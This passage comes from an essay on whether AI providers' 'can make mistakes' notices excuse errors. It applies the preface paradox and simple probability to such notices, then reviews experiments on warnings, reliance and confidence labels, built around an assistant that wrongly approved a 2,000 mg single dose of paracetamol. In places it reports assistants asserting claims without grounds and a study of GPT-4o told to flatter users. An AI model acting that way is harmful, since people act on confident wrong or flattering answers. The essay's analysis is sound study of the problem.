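But what did he accept? Falls are part of skiing, and a skier has a fair idea of how likely they are and what makes them likelier. She doesn't accept a badly maintained lift merely because she knows that lifts sometimes fail. The man knew that the assistant makes mistakes. He didn't know how often it makes them about doses, or that it might overlook a limit he had never heard of. Nor was it stupid of him to expect a right answer, given that paracetamol is one of the most familiar medicines in the world and that the assistant answered without hesitation. Knowing that something may go wrong is in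 any case different from agreeing to bear the loss. Saul's reckless victim knew the streets were dangerous and still didn't consent to the mugging. (The comparison is hard on providers, who wish their users no harm, and consent can excuse a risk much more easily than a robbery.)

The objection is stronger when the user's knowledge is more specific. A pharmacist who knows that a particular model confuses single and daily limits, but still relies on it and takes four tablets, can hardly say that it misled her. Nor can a user who reads that the assistant hasn't checked the single-dose limit and takes the tablets without checking it. Both understood the risk that harmed them and could easily have avoided it. Neither has a complaint against the provider if it also took reasonable care. But if it left a known and easily corrected fault in place, it was still negligent, even though they were reckless.

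Users' acceptance of risk therefore excuses providers only when the three conditions hold, and the general knowledge that chatbots make mistakes doesn't satisfy the first.

### If the model asserts nothing

The assurance view may not apply to an assistant. Moran's speaker freely assumes responsibility. Hinchman's speaker intends her listener to gain a right to believe her by recognising that intention. A language model may do neither. If so, its reply about the dose wasn't an assertion, and the man was wrong to think that anyone had told him anything.

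Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone indifferent to the truth. His bullshitter also means to hide that indifference, so a model without intentions couldn't bullshit in his sense. Webber takes the core case of bullshit to be a statement that the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves, which sounds very like what a chatbot produces.

The duty not to mislead applies even if an assistant asserts nothing and its provider therefore has no false assertion to answer for. A manufacturer who carelessly sells a faulty kitchen scale is to blame for the ruined cake, though the scale asserts nothing. If an assistant is this kind of instrument, its maker owes buyers what other instrument makers owe them, including some indication of how accurate it is and for what purposes.

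Alternatively, the speaker may be the provider. At many railway stations, software assembles announcements from recorded words, and no employee intends the particular sentence that sends passengers to platform 4. If the train leaves from platform 9, the passengers will rightly say that the railway told them the wrong platform. The best objection to this comparison is that a railway can list every announcement its system might make, while a provider can't foresee what its model will write. But the provider chose to release a system whose answers it couldn't foresee, and to make those answers sound knowledgeable.

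Google tries to avoid responsibility for Gemini's answers by stating on a help page that they don't represent its views. If a friend asks the man why he thought 2,000 mg was safe, he can't refer the friend to anyone who will justify the claim, because the model can't take responsibility for it and Google has already declined to.

On Leth's approach, a speaker's responsibility depends on what the listener had good reason to assume, so she can't settle it by announcing her intentions afterwards or somewhere else. Leth is writing about human speakers, but the reasoning also applies to AI assistants. People who ask a company's product a question and get a direct answer have good reason to think that someone stands behind it, and customers who ask on a pharmacy's website have even better reason. A disclaimer on a help page does little to change that. Google could change it by stating above each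 medical answer, in ordinary type, that nobody at the company has checked the answer or vouches for it. That would honestly withdraw the guarantee, but Google would still have to explain why it chose to show people the answer.

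## What does "some of this may be wrong" tell a reader about any one claim?

Authors admitted to unspecified errors long before chatbots existed. In a preface, a scholar typically thanks her colleagues and adds that any remaining mistakes are her own. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed that some authors go further and admit that their book will inevitably contain mistakes. The puzzle he drew from this applies quite directly to the notices on AI assistants.

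Suppose a historian writes a book that makes many claims, each of which she has researched and believes. Readers found errors in her earlier books, in sentences she had been just as sure of, so she also believes that at least one claim in this book is false. The paradox is that she seems perfectly rational even though she knows her beliefs can't all be true.

Makinson distinguished the preface paradox from an older puzzle about remarks like "I believe that there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong". That speaker mentions only the possibility of error, while the historian believes there is one. "Gemini can make mistakes" also mentions only a possibility. Google comes closer to the preface on its help page for AI Overviews, where it says that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". Starting from this stronger admission is fairer to the providers, because a reader who learns little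 from "at least one of these claims is false" will learn even less from "one of them could be".

### Ways out of the paradox

Some philosophers accept the inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a similar problem that Henry Kyburg had encountered in 1961. Suppose it is rational to believe anything that is at least 99% likely. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, a person can then rationally believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one of them will win. These beliefs form a contradiction only if he has to combine them into one, and Kyburg denied that he has to. On his view, rational belief is not closed under conjunction, which means that someone can rationally believe each of many claims without being entitled to believe that all of them are true, because the small risks add up.

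A game devised by Richard Foley, and retold in Clarke's *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, makes this more attractive. Ten cups stand on a table, and nine of them each have a pea underneath. The player has to predict what is under each cup, winning $1 for a right answer and paying $1 for a wrong one. Her best strategy is to bet "pea" on all ten, although she knows that one bet will lose. She is certain to finish $8 up, whereas betting "no pea" on one cup chosen at random and "pea" on the rest would earn her $6.40 on average.

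On Kyburg's view, a speaker may assert every sentence and add a general admission of error. But each sentence still has to be likely enough on its own, and the required likelihood can depend on how bad a mistake would be. If the penalty in Foley's game rises from $1 to $20, a player who bets "pea" on every cup wins $9 on nine cups and loses $20 on the empty one, for a net loss of $11. She can't skip the empty cup because she doesn't know which it is, so if the rules let her decline bets, she should decline all ten. A user who wants dosing advice is in much the same position, because she can't tell from a standing notice which claims are wrong.

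Other philosophers keep closure, so on their view the historian has to give up one of her beliefs. Kim, in *This paper surely contains some errors*, argues that she should give up the belief that her book contains errors. He points out that authors hardly ever say flatly that their books contain errors, but write that there are "surely" or "undoubtedly" some. He takes these words to indicate evidence that the author expects to exist but doesn't have and couldn't describe. (Benton, in *Lotteries and Prefaces*, notices the same hesitancy.) If Kim is right, the historian can assert every sentence in her book because her preface gives her no good reason to believe that any of them is false.

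The alternative is to keep the admission and give up the claims. Kim accepts this when an author's past mistakes are real statistical evidence of error. The author is then like someone holding a lottery ticket, and Kim doesn't think it rational to believe outright that a particular ticket will lose. Providers are much more likely than historians to be in this position because they can count errors over thousands of answers. On Kim's view, a provider that has measured a substantial error rate can't present its disclaimer as mere modesty, as a historian could, and its assistant should already be stating the claims less flatly.

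Makinson tentatively answers that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the collection is not. Clarke thinks the author was never inconsistent, because the preface and the body of the book belong to different contexts. He imagines a historian, Jennifer, who has just finished a series of lectures. A Professor Socrates objects that, by making so many claims, she has arrogantly claimed to have made no errors. Jennifer denies this and says she is sure she has made some errors, but there isn't any one claim she wants to retract.

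Her reply seems entirely reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone in the audience decide whether to believe her about a particular date.

### How far the odds move

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true, and an error in one doesn't make errors in the others more or less likely. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. So the answer probably contains at least one false claim, even though each claim is probably true.

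Now suppose the reader learns for certain that at least one of the 20 is false. How much less should she believe the claim she cares about? Let *e* be the chance that any one claim is false and *n* the number of claims. If her claim is false, then at least one claim is false, so Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information) takes a simple form:

chance that her claim is false, given that at least one is = *e* / (1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*)

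With *e* at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Claims covered (*n*) | Chance that all are true | Chance that a given claim is false, once the reader learns that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 77% | 22% |
| 20 | 36% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.03% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 5.00% |

For the 20-claim answer, the reader's doubt about her claim rises from 5% to 7.8%. But a standing notice covers everything the assistant tells anyone, and with that many claims in the formula, her doubt stays at about 5%.

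The top row of the table shows why nobody writes such a preface for a one-sentence book. If the book's only sentence were "You can take 2,000 mg", a preface admitting an error would retract its only claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kyburg might defend his tolerance of inconsistency along these lines, since inconsistency is easier to accept when it is spread over many claims than when there are only a few. But an admission of error spread over many claims also gives readers little information about any one of them. A provider can comfortably print the notice under every answer because it casts almost no doubt on any particular answer.

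A chart that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, puts the share of wrong claims at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, with about seven correct claims in an average answer from either. OpenAI has newer models now, but "can make mistakes" is equally true of both of these, even though GPT-4o's claims were wrong nearly three times as often. If errors were independent and every answer were of average length, roughly 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 66% of GPT-4o's would contain at least one wrong claim. OpenAI reports much lower shares, 4.8% and 20.6%, but it counted only answers with a *major* wrong claim, so the gap doesn't show that the errors cluster.

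### If the errors are correlated

Errors probably cluster to some extent, since an assistant that misreads a web page may get several things wrong at once. Suppose the 20 claims come from four pages, five from each, and for each page there is a 5% chance that the assistant gets all five claims wrong. Each claim is still 95% likely to be true, but the chance that the whole answer is right rises from 36% to 81%. Learning that at least one claim is false then raises the chance that any one claim is false from 5% to 27%. If the 20 claims were either all true or all false, that chance would rise to 100%.

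So when errors cluster, an admission about one particular answer can be quite informative. Clustering doesn't make the standing notice informative, because that notice covers so many unrelated answers that at least one error is practically certain anyway. Clustering helps a reader more once she has found a specific mistake, because she then has good reason to distrust the claims around it.

### The newcomer

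The calculation assumes the reader already knows how often the assistant is wrong. A provider can fairly reply that some readers don't, and that someone who thinks computers never make mistakes would learn a lot from the notice.

Suppose a newcomer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be infallible or to get 5% of its claims wrong. She should then give any one claim a 2.5% chance of being false. If she reads the notice and believes it, that chance doubles to 5%, which is a bigger proportional change than the reader of the 20-claim answer had reason to make.

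Kim's account of what prefaces are for supports this reply. An author who admits that she is fallible invites readers to argue with her, while one who admits no possibility of error presents her book as an oracle that readers can only interpret. Kim mentions Wittgenstein, who wrote in the preface to the *Tractatus* that the truth of its thoughts seemed to him unassailable. A disclaimer is useful to a newcomer if it teaches her that her assistant is not an oracle.

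A reader who doesn't already know that AI makes mistakes can learn it from the disclaimer, but only once. She still can't work out how many mistakes to expect. Suppose she wonders whether 1% or 30% of the assistant's claims are wrong. Over a thousand claims, at least one error is practically certain at either rate, so the disclaimer isn't evidence for one rate over the other.

### Claims without grounds

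A provider might hope that the notice makes it acceptable for the assistant to state things without good grounds, because the provider has admitted that some of the answers will be wrong.

The assistant ignored the single-dose limit, so it had no good grounds for approving 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, with or without a notice. The same notice would have appeared under any other answer, including the opposite one, that the man must not take more than 1,000 mg at a time. Since the notice would support every answer equally, it gives the assistant no reason to assert any of them.

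None of the solutions to the paradox avoids this. Kyburg requires each claim to be probable enough, Kim assumes that the historian has good evidence for each of her claims, and Clarke's Jennifer has carefully researched every one. They disagree about what the author may believe about the whole book, but all start with an author who is justified in making each claim.

The provider would still need grounds for its answer, though weaker ones, if the notice softened "you can take 2,000 mg" to "you can probably take 2,000 mg". A check of the daily total alone doesn't provide them. Kim allows, in a footnote, that a speaker who begins by admitting that she might be wrong weakens the force of what follows. But the notice would soften every claim by the same amount, including the correct statement that the daily maximum is 4,000 mg. A user who discounted both claims equally would trust the correct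 one too little and the 2,000 mg claim too much.

Benton's comparison of lotteries and prefaces suggests that a high success rate can supply only part of the missing grounds. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose, yet most people would deny that the holder *knows* his ticket will lose. A sentence in a history book can count as knowledge even if it is less likely to be true, because the author looked into that particular matter. A user who knows only that 95% of an assistant's claims are right is more like the ticket holder, since he has the same figure for every claim and no evidence about this one in particular. He can reasonably act on a claim when little is at stake. A good citation would give him grounds for the particular claim.

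### How far is an assistant like an author?

The comparison with a human author flatters the notice in several ways. The historian has checked each sentence, or is supposed to have. (Authors do copy dates from one another, and an assistant that searches the web also checks some of what it tells people, so the difference here is partly one of degree.)

Kim shows why checking matters with the example of a job applicant who hands in an application with the remark "There are probably errors in the application". This would be very strange, and the obvious response is to tell the applicant to go over it again. The same remark is acceptable from a historian because she has already gone over her book several times, and the errors that remain are the ones she couldn't find. A provider can say the same about its assistant only if it has made a comparable effort. Finding the error about single doses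 would probably not have taken a very long search, since the limit is printed on the label.

The historian also signs her book, and in the customary preface that Makinson describes, she thanks her colleagues and states that the remaining errors are her "sole responsibility". She admits her fallibility so that the people who helped her aren't blamed. OpenAI and Microsoft make a similar admission, but their terms of use leave the checking to users. The historian's readers might well be less forgiving if she told them that finding the errors was their job.

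Finally, Makinson's author believes that his new book contains errors because readers and reviewers corrected his earlier ones, and such corrections can go into a later edition. An assistant's answer often has one reader, who may never find out that it was wrong. The provider can use complaints to train a better model, which will help the next person who asks about paracetamol but not the man who has already taken the tablets.

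Unlike the historian, the provider can test the assistant on thousands of questions with known answers and find out how often it fails and on what kinds of question. The provider therefore has much better evidence than she does for admitting that there may be errors, but it is also harder to justify an admission that includes none of those findings.

### When someone knows where the errors are

Suppose the historian is confident about nine of her ten chapters but wrote the tenth from memory. In the preface she says only that some errors undoubtedly remain. This is true, but her readers will naturally assume that she doesn't know where the errors are, and will trust the tenth chapter as much as the others. She has misled them by not mentioning that she wrote it from memory, although she could easily have done so.

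A general admission that some claims may be wrong can hide one that is probably false. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 19 each have a 1% chance of being false and the last has an 81% chance. The average is 5%. No standing notice gives readers this average, but even a reader who knew it would think the last claim 95% likely to be true, when it is probably false.

An AI assistant resembles the historian with the weak tenth chapter if it has a usable signal about which of its claims are doubtful. Kalai and colleagues discuss a comparison that suggests it sometimes does. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. If o4-mini had declined that often at random, its share of right answers would have fallen to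 about 12%. The newer model still got 22% right, so it was probably declining mostly questions it would have got wrong. The comparison is rough because these are two different models. The confidence ratings in the dosing test by Kousar and colleagues were a much less useful signal.

A provider whose system has no reliable signal hides nothing by showing only a general notice, because it has nothing more specific to show. A provider that has a reliable signal and still shows only that notice is much more like the historian, because it lets users assume that all the answers are equally doubtful when it could show them that some are more doubtful than others. How well providers can turn such signals into labels people understand is a separate question.

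A warning can be useful even if it doesn't identify which claims are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the preface to Siddhartha Mukherjee's history of cancer, in which he warns that he has given some people false names and deliberately confused their identities to protect their privacy. His readers then know not to try to trace those people, and they can take the medical history at face value. Similarly, a provider that found its assistant was weak on single-dose limits could say so above the assistant's answers about medicines, without knowing which answers were wrong.

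## Do standing "can make mistakes" notices change what people do?

A notice can change behaviour without giving anyone new information. Drivers know that crashes happen, but a chime still gets some of them to fasten their seat belts. Readers learn almost nothing about any one claim from "can make mistakes", but it might still remind them to think twice or look something up. Only experiments can settle whether it does, and the surprisingly few that exist have conflicting results.

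### The medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's real notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, written to fit either of two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, the student read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other, and could then change the answer. Some students, chosen at random, saw the prominent warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The rest saw no warning.

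Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues estimate that the odds of changing were 1.09 times as high with the notice as without it (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

The paper's title is stronger than this result, because the trial failed to find an effect but did not rule one out. If students change 15.3% of their diagnoses without a notice, the bottom of that interval corresponds to roughly 8% with one, and the top to roughly 32%. The notice could have halved or doubled ChatGPT's influence, and either effect would have been hard to detect in this trial. The interval is wide because students changed so few diagnoses. They had three cases each, and fewer than 90 of their 558 decisions were changes.

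Kıyak and colleagues think the students already found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could hardly lower their reliance on it further. Researchers who study advice measure its "weight", meaning how far a person moves towards it. Someone who guesses 400, hears 600 from an adviser and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The students' average was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier pooled analysis of such studies.

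This is plausible, but the comparison with 0.30 is unreliable. With only two diagnoses to choose from, a student either switched or didn't, so 0.15 is little more than the share of diagnoses that changed. A student who was 30% persuaded by ChatGPT's argument would probably have kept her diagnosis and counted as zero. She might also have kept it because the case was balanced.

Doctors in general also seem to have room to become more cautious about AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, could consult GPT-4o about six invented cases. About 70% did so. Despite the course, the physicians whose version contained deliberate errors did significantly worse.

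Both diagnoses fitted every case, so no student was wrong to switch or to stay. Even a large drop in switching would not have shown that the notice improved anyone's judgement. There is one hint that the notice made students argue back a little more. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of students with the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. If the notice had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cut-off.

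### A tutor that warned its students

Most of the results that favour warnings come from one group at the University of Toronto. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied students on a university database course in March and April 2024. The 199 students who completed the assignment answered a hard multiple-choice question alone and could then revise their answers with a chatbot tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the researchers instructed the model to end every reply with a warning. In one example, the tutor reminded the student "to verify this information for your specific problem" because it "may not have full knowledge about your context".

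The tutor turned out to be bad at this question, which was unplanned but useful to the researchers. After using it, students scored on average 0.10 lower on the question, which was worth one mark, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the warnings and by 0.14 among the rest (p = 0.06). The warned students also changed slightly fewer of their selections, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26, but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The clearest difference was that they wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = 0.03), perhaps because a warning about missing context prompted them to supply more of it.

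Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend such disclaimers as an easy way to reduce overreliance. The results are encouraging but inconclusive, since neither the effect on marks nor the effect on the number of changes was statistically significant. The marks are also hard to interpret because the tutor's help did harm on average, so students tended to gain by ignoring it. A warning that made them more discerning would have produced much the same marks as one that made them dismiss everything the tutor said.

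The experiment also counts against relying too much on a floor effect, the idea that warnings change little because people already distrust AI. Before they met the tutor, these students rated chatbots only 3.15 out of 7 for accuracy and reliability, yet they still followed its advice and got lower marks as a result. People who say they distrust AI may still rely on it enough for a warning to make a difference.

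### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most informative experiment of the group because it measured both kinds of error. This is the experiment whose result Blanchard and colleagues summarised as reduced overreliance without a general increase in appropriate reliance. The researchers recruited 400 US adults online and gave each of them two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans or sweets to count by eye. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o (August 2024 version), and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

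Each participant saw one of four versions of the advice. One was plain. Another ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", since the assistant "may not have complete information about your context". The highlighted version marked in pink and red the words that GPT-4o had generated with less confidence. The "implicit answer" version gave the reasoning, but participants had to work out the recommended answer from it.

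The table below gives the rates of overreliance and underreliance, calculated from the published results. It covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

| Version of the advice | LSAT: followed bad advice | LSAT: rejected good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: rejected good advice |
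|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighted | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the LSAT questions, participants followed bad advice less often and good advice more often with the disclaimer. The highlighting and the implicit answer reduced overreliance more, but participants also appeared to reject more good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson combine the two errors by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice, so someone who can't tell good advice from bad scores 1. The score rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04), and no other version improved it significantly.

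In the jar task, the disclaimer barely changed the score, from 1.32 to 1.38. People followed less of the bad advice, but also less of the good advice. The implicit answer did even worse, probably because many participants didn't think the extra arithmetic was worth the effort.

The LSAT result is tentative. The researchers made 36 comparisons of this kind and, as they had announced in advance, did not correct for the number of tests. If none of the versions had an effect, about two of the 36 p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Eight did, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but the disclaimer's 0.04 is the weakest of the eight. Participants who saw the disclaimer also didn't get significantly more answers right than those who saw plain advice.

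People who followed advice usually became more confident, whether or not it was right. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only version with which people clearly gained less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice. This is one other good sign, because a user who feels less sure of a wrong answer is more likely to come back to it.

### Less trust, same influence

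Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested ChatGPT's notice on readers of a misleading article. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. About 600 US adults read either this article or a harmless one about a retiring radio host, and one group read the notice right after the misleading article. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics.

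The article shifted readers' opinions, and the notice made no detectable difference. Spearing and colleagues calculated that the results were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had some effect, which they count as moderate evidence. This is more informative than the trial with the medical students, and the floor explanation doesn't fit it, because here the article had an influence that the notice could have reduced.

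Another group first read a longer warning, a 174-word explanation of why AI-written text can be biased or invented. They came to trust AI-generated information less in general, but the article influenced them just as much. In a further experiment with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues added a short correction after a new article, telling readers that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and summarising the criticisms. The correction reduced the article's influence, and combining it with a general warning beforehand left no measurable influence. The correction alone was not significantly better than the general warning alone. A provider can also only attach a correction to an error it has already found.

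In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested banners that stayed above the chat throughout a live conversation, which is closer to ordinary use than measuring agreement with an opinion about taxes. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that had been instructed to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI changed nothing the researchers measured. A more specific banner, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", made people trust the chatbot a little less and consider it less objective, but didn't reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to make amends.

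The confidence intervals are consistent with a small benefit from the specific banner, but not a large one. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that notices about factual mistakes have the same weakness, but their experiment can't show whether they do. Flattery may be harder to discount than a wrong date, because it concerns users' views of themselves. Still, a similar split appears in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a 2025 survey experiment with a representative sample of UK adults. People who saw a policy text labeled as AI-generated thought it less accurate, but their support for the policy did not measurably change.

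A provider that measured only trust would have concluded that several of these warnings worked.

### Why the results differ

Blanchard and colleagues judge general warnings to have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they review. This verdict adds less than it might seem to, because only three of the 18 studies in their table test a general warning: the trial with the medical students, the experiments with the economics article and the experiment with the LSAT questions. The review also leaves out the tutor experiment. Judging whether general warnings work therefore depends on explaining why these few experiments disagree.

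| Participants | Warning | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 medical students | ChatGPT's own notice, displayed prominently | Ambiguous diagnoses | No effect found, but a wide interval |
| About 600 US adults, in six groups | ChatGPT's own notice, after an article | Opinions about economics | No effect found, with moderate evidence of none |
| 199 database students | Reminder to verify, at the end of each reply | One hard course question | Fewer marks lost, just short of significance |
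| 400 US adults, in four groups | Reminder to verify, at the end of the advice | Logic questions and bean jars | Better reliance on the logic questions only |

Placement and wording are the obvious possible explanations for the difference. The warning that seemed to help appeared inside the answer, in the assistant's own voice, and included a reason for doubt, namely that the assistant might not know the user's circumstances. The experiments with ChatGPT's notice used a line that is separate from the answers and includes no reason.

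Familiarity may matter as much. Many of the medical students had probably seen ChatGPT's notice before, including those in the group without it. If so, the trial measured the effect of seeing it again, which could be nothing even if the notice had taught them something the first time. The Toronto group's reminders were probably new to most of their readers. Since the experiments differ in placement, wording and familiarity, nobody can yet say which of these matters. A trial could easily isolate placement by showing the same sentence inside the answer to some readers and outside it to others.

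The LSAT questions and the bean jars make a cleaner comparison, because the same people saw the same disclaimer in the same place. Rereading a logic question can reveal the flaw in a bad argument, but it doesn't help anyone count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. So a disclaimer may work when thinking again is enough to expose the error. The advice about the jars was also longer, which may explain some of the difference. The paracetamol question is more like the jars, because someone who has never heard of a single-dose limit has to look at the packet and won't discover the limit by thinking harder about the answer.

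These experiments leave open whether a notice would send him to the packet. Bo, Wan and Anderson reminded people to verify the advice but had asked them not to consult outside sources, because that would have made the results harder to interpret. Blanchard and colleagues complain that nearly every study in the field measures reliance, while few measure whether people became sceptical or checked anything. They class all three general-warning studies in their table as measuring reliance alone. "Check important info" is an instruction to verify, but the research has mostly tested whether people who read such notices change their minds on the spot.

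More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who told people where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, these people became better at spotting its errors and deciding when to rely on it.

The age of the models matters less here than in tests of accuracy, because in most of these experiments the researchers chose which advice would be wrong. But people's trust in assistants before they see any warning may have changed since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If users have grown more trusting, a notice could reduce their reliance by more, but they may also have more reason to ignore it.

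### What people already know

The argument for the notice is strongest for newcomers who think computers never make mistakes, but few such people seem to be left. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, which produces public service advertising. Of these, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and another 18% thought it rarely does. Only 36, about 2%, thought it never does.

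Of the 890 respondents who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked AI output at least some of the time, and 13% said they "always" did. These figures are probably too high, because nobody observed the checking, the question came after others about AI's mistakes, and most people prefer to describe themselves as careful. Only a quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would not catch an error that looks as ordinary as 2,000 mg of paracetamol.

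Kelley and colleagues then showed people possible notices and let them mark each phrase as helpful or unhelpful. Participants marked "Verify the results" as helpful four times as often as unhelpful, but "AI can make mistakes" only 1.5 times as often. Some wanted to know how to check answers quickly, which topics are more reliable and what percentage of answers contain errors. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear instructions for checking, though they say new users may need reminders more often.

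Google has an interest in the study's findings. Three of the five authors work there, the company supported the study, and it would presumably like a reason to warn Gemini's users less. The researchers also recommend that companies describe how their products are improving and how rigorously they test them, which would suit the companies' marketing. None of this makes the ratings wrong, but they measure what people like to read, and a popular phrase can still have no effect on anyone. Kelley and colleagues did not test whether people who saw "Verify the results" verified anything.

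People are also poor judges of whether a notice has influenced them. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study of 52 people, asked participants to rate a disclaimer's influence on a five-point scale. The average rating was between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was a disclaimer, depending on its position, and 3.12 when there was none. Some participants commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest, so a warning could increase trust, but a few open-ended comments are not enough to establish that it does.

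### Seeing the same line every day

Every experiment described so far was short, but regular users of an assistant see its notice thousands of times and will probably stop noticing it. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a 2026 paper on manipulative chatbots, cites *From Warning to Wallpaper*, earlier work by Anderson and colleagues on computer security warnings.

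A standing notice is especially likely to lose its effect with repetition because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. If an assistant is right 95 times out of 100, the user sees the notice under 95 correct answers. He won't notice all five errors either, so in his experience the warning is nearly always a false alarm. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect their own disclaimer to lose its effect in this way. They suggest that fixed disclaimers may work best for new users and for tools that people use only occasionally, and that warnings might stay effective longer if they appeared only where errors are particularly likely.

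Growing trust also makes the notices less effective. One respondent to the survey by Kelley and colleagues checked the results at first but became more trusting after using AI for a while. Others didn't check because checking would take up the time they were using AI to save. As people like these come to notice the reminder less, they also become less inclined to act on it.

People may pay less attention to standing chatbot notices as they get used to them, but this is still an inference from other kinds of warning. *Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closest to testing it with chatbots. The study recruited US users of ChatGPT and Claude to install a browser extension that pointed out risks during their own conversations over several weeks. The paper cites research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings, and it recommends limiting redundant ones. It also notes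 that week-to-week differences in its results may have come from changes in what participants used the chatbots for, or from a growing awareness that the study was about risk. It calls for longer trials to see whether attention lasts after the novelty fades. Even a longer trial of these warnings would not settle how people respond to a fixed notice, because the warnings concerned particular problems in a conversation.

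There seems to be no published experiment that follows people for months with and without an assistant's standing notice. A provider could run one far more easily than a university could. It could do so without hiding the notice from anybody, by randomly varying its size, wording or frequency and counting how often people open a source or question an answer. If Google recorded whether people opened more links during its test of a larger notice on AI Overviews, it has better evidence about notices in everyday use than any of these experiments can provide.

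## Do labels that mark doubt about a particular answer work better?

An assistant that is unsure about the 2,000 mg dose can show its doubt in several ways. It can write "I'm not sure, but you can take four tablets", in the first person, or "It's unclear, but you can take four tablets", which leaves open whose doubt it is. It can print a percentage or a label such as "low confidence" under the answer. It can also highlight only the doubtful part, here the figure of 2,000. Unlike a standing notice, these markers can vary from one answer to the next, so they can show users where an error is likely. They help only if they reflect how likely the answer is to be wrong and users understand them.

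### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the percentage of answers marked with it that are right. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and marks 50 "90%" and the other 50 "60%". If 45 of the answers marked "90%" and 30 of those marked "60%" are right, both figures are calibrated. If only 35 of the answers marked "90%" are right, which is 70%, that figure is 20 points too high. Averaged over all 100 answers, the gap is 10 points, which researchers call the expected calibration error.

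A useful label has to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as be calibrated. In the calibrated case, 75 of the 100 answers are right, so the assistant could print "75%" under every answer and still be perfectly calibrated. Users would learn the error rate, but not which answers to check. The usual measure of separation is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random labels score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1. The labels in the example score 0.70, if ties count as half.

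A miscalibrated confidence label is misleading. The warning "can make mistakes" is true of almost any assistant, but a "90%" label on a particular answer can be false. If only 70% of the answers labeled "90%" are right, a user who believes the label expects one error in ten and gets three. The provider could have avoided this by counting how often its "90%" answers were right. Labels that are too low also mislead, because users will reject good answers or waste time checking them.

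### How well calibrated are current models?

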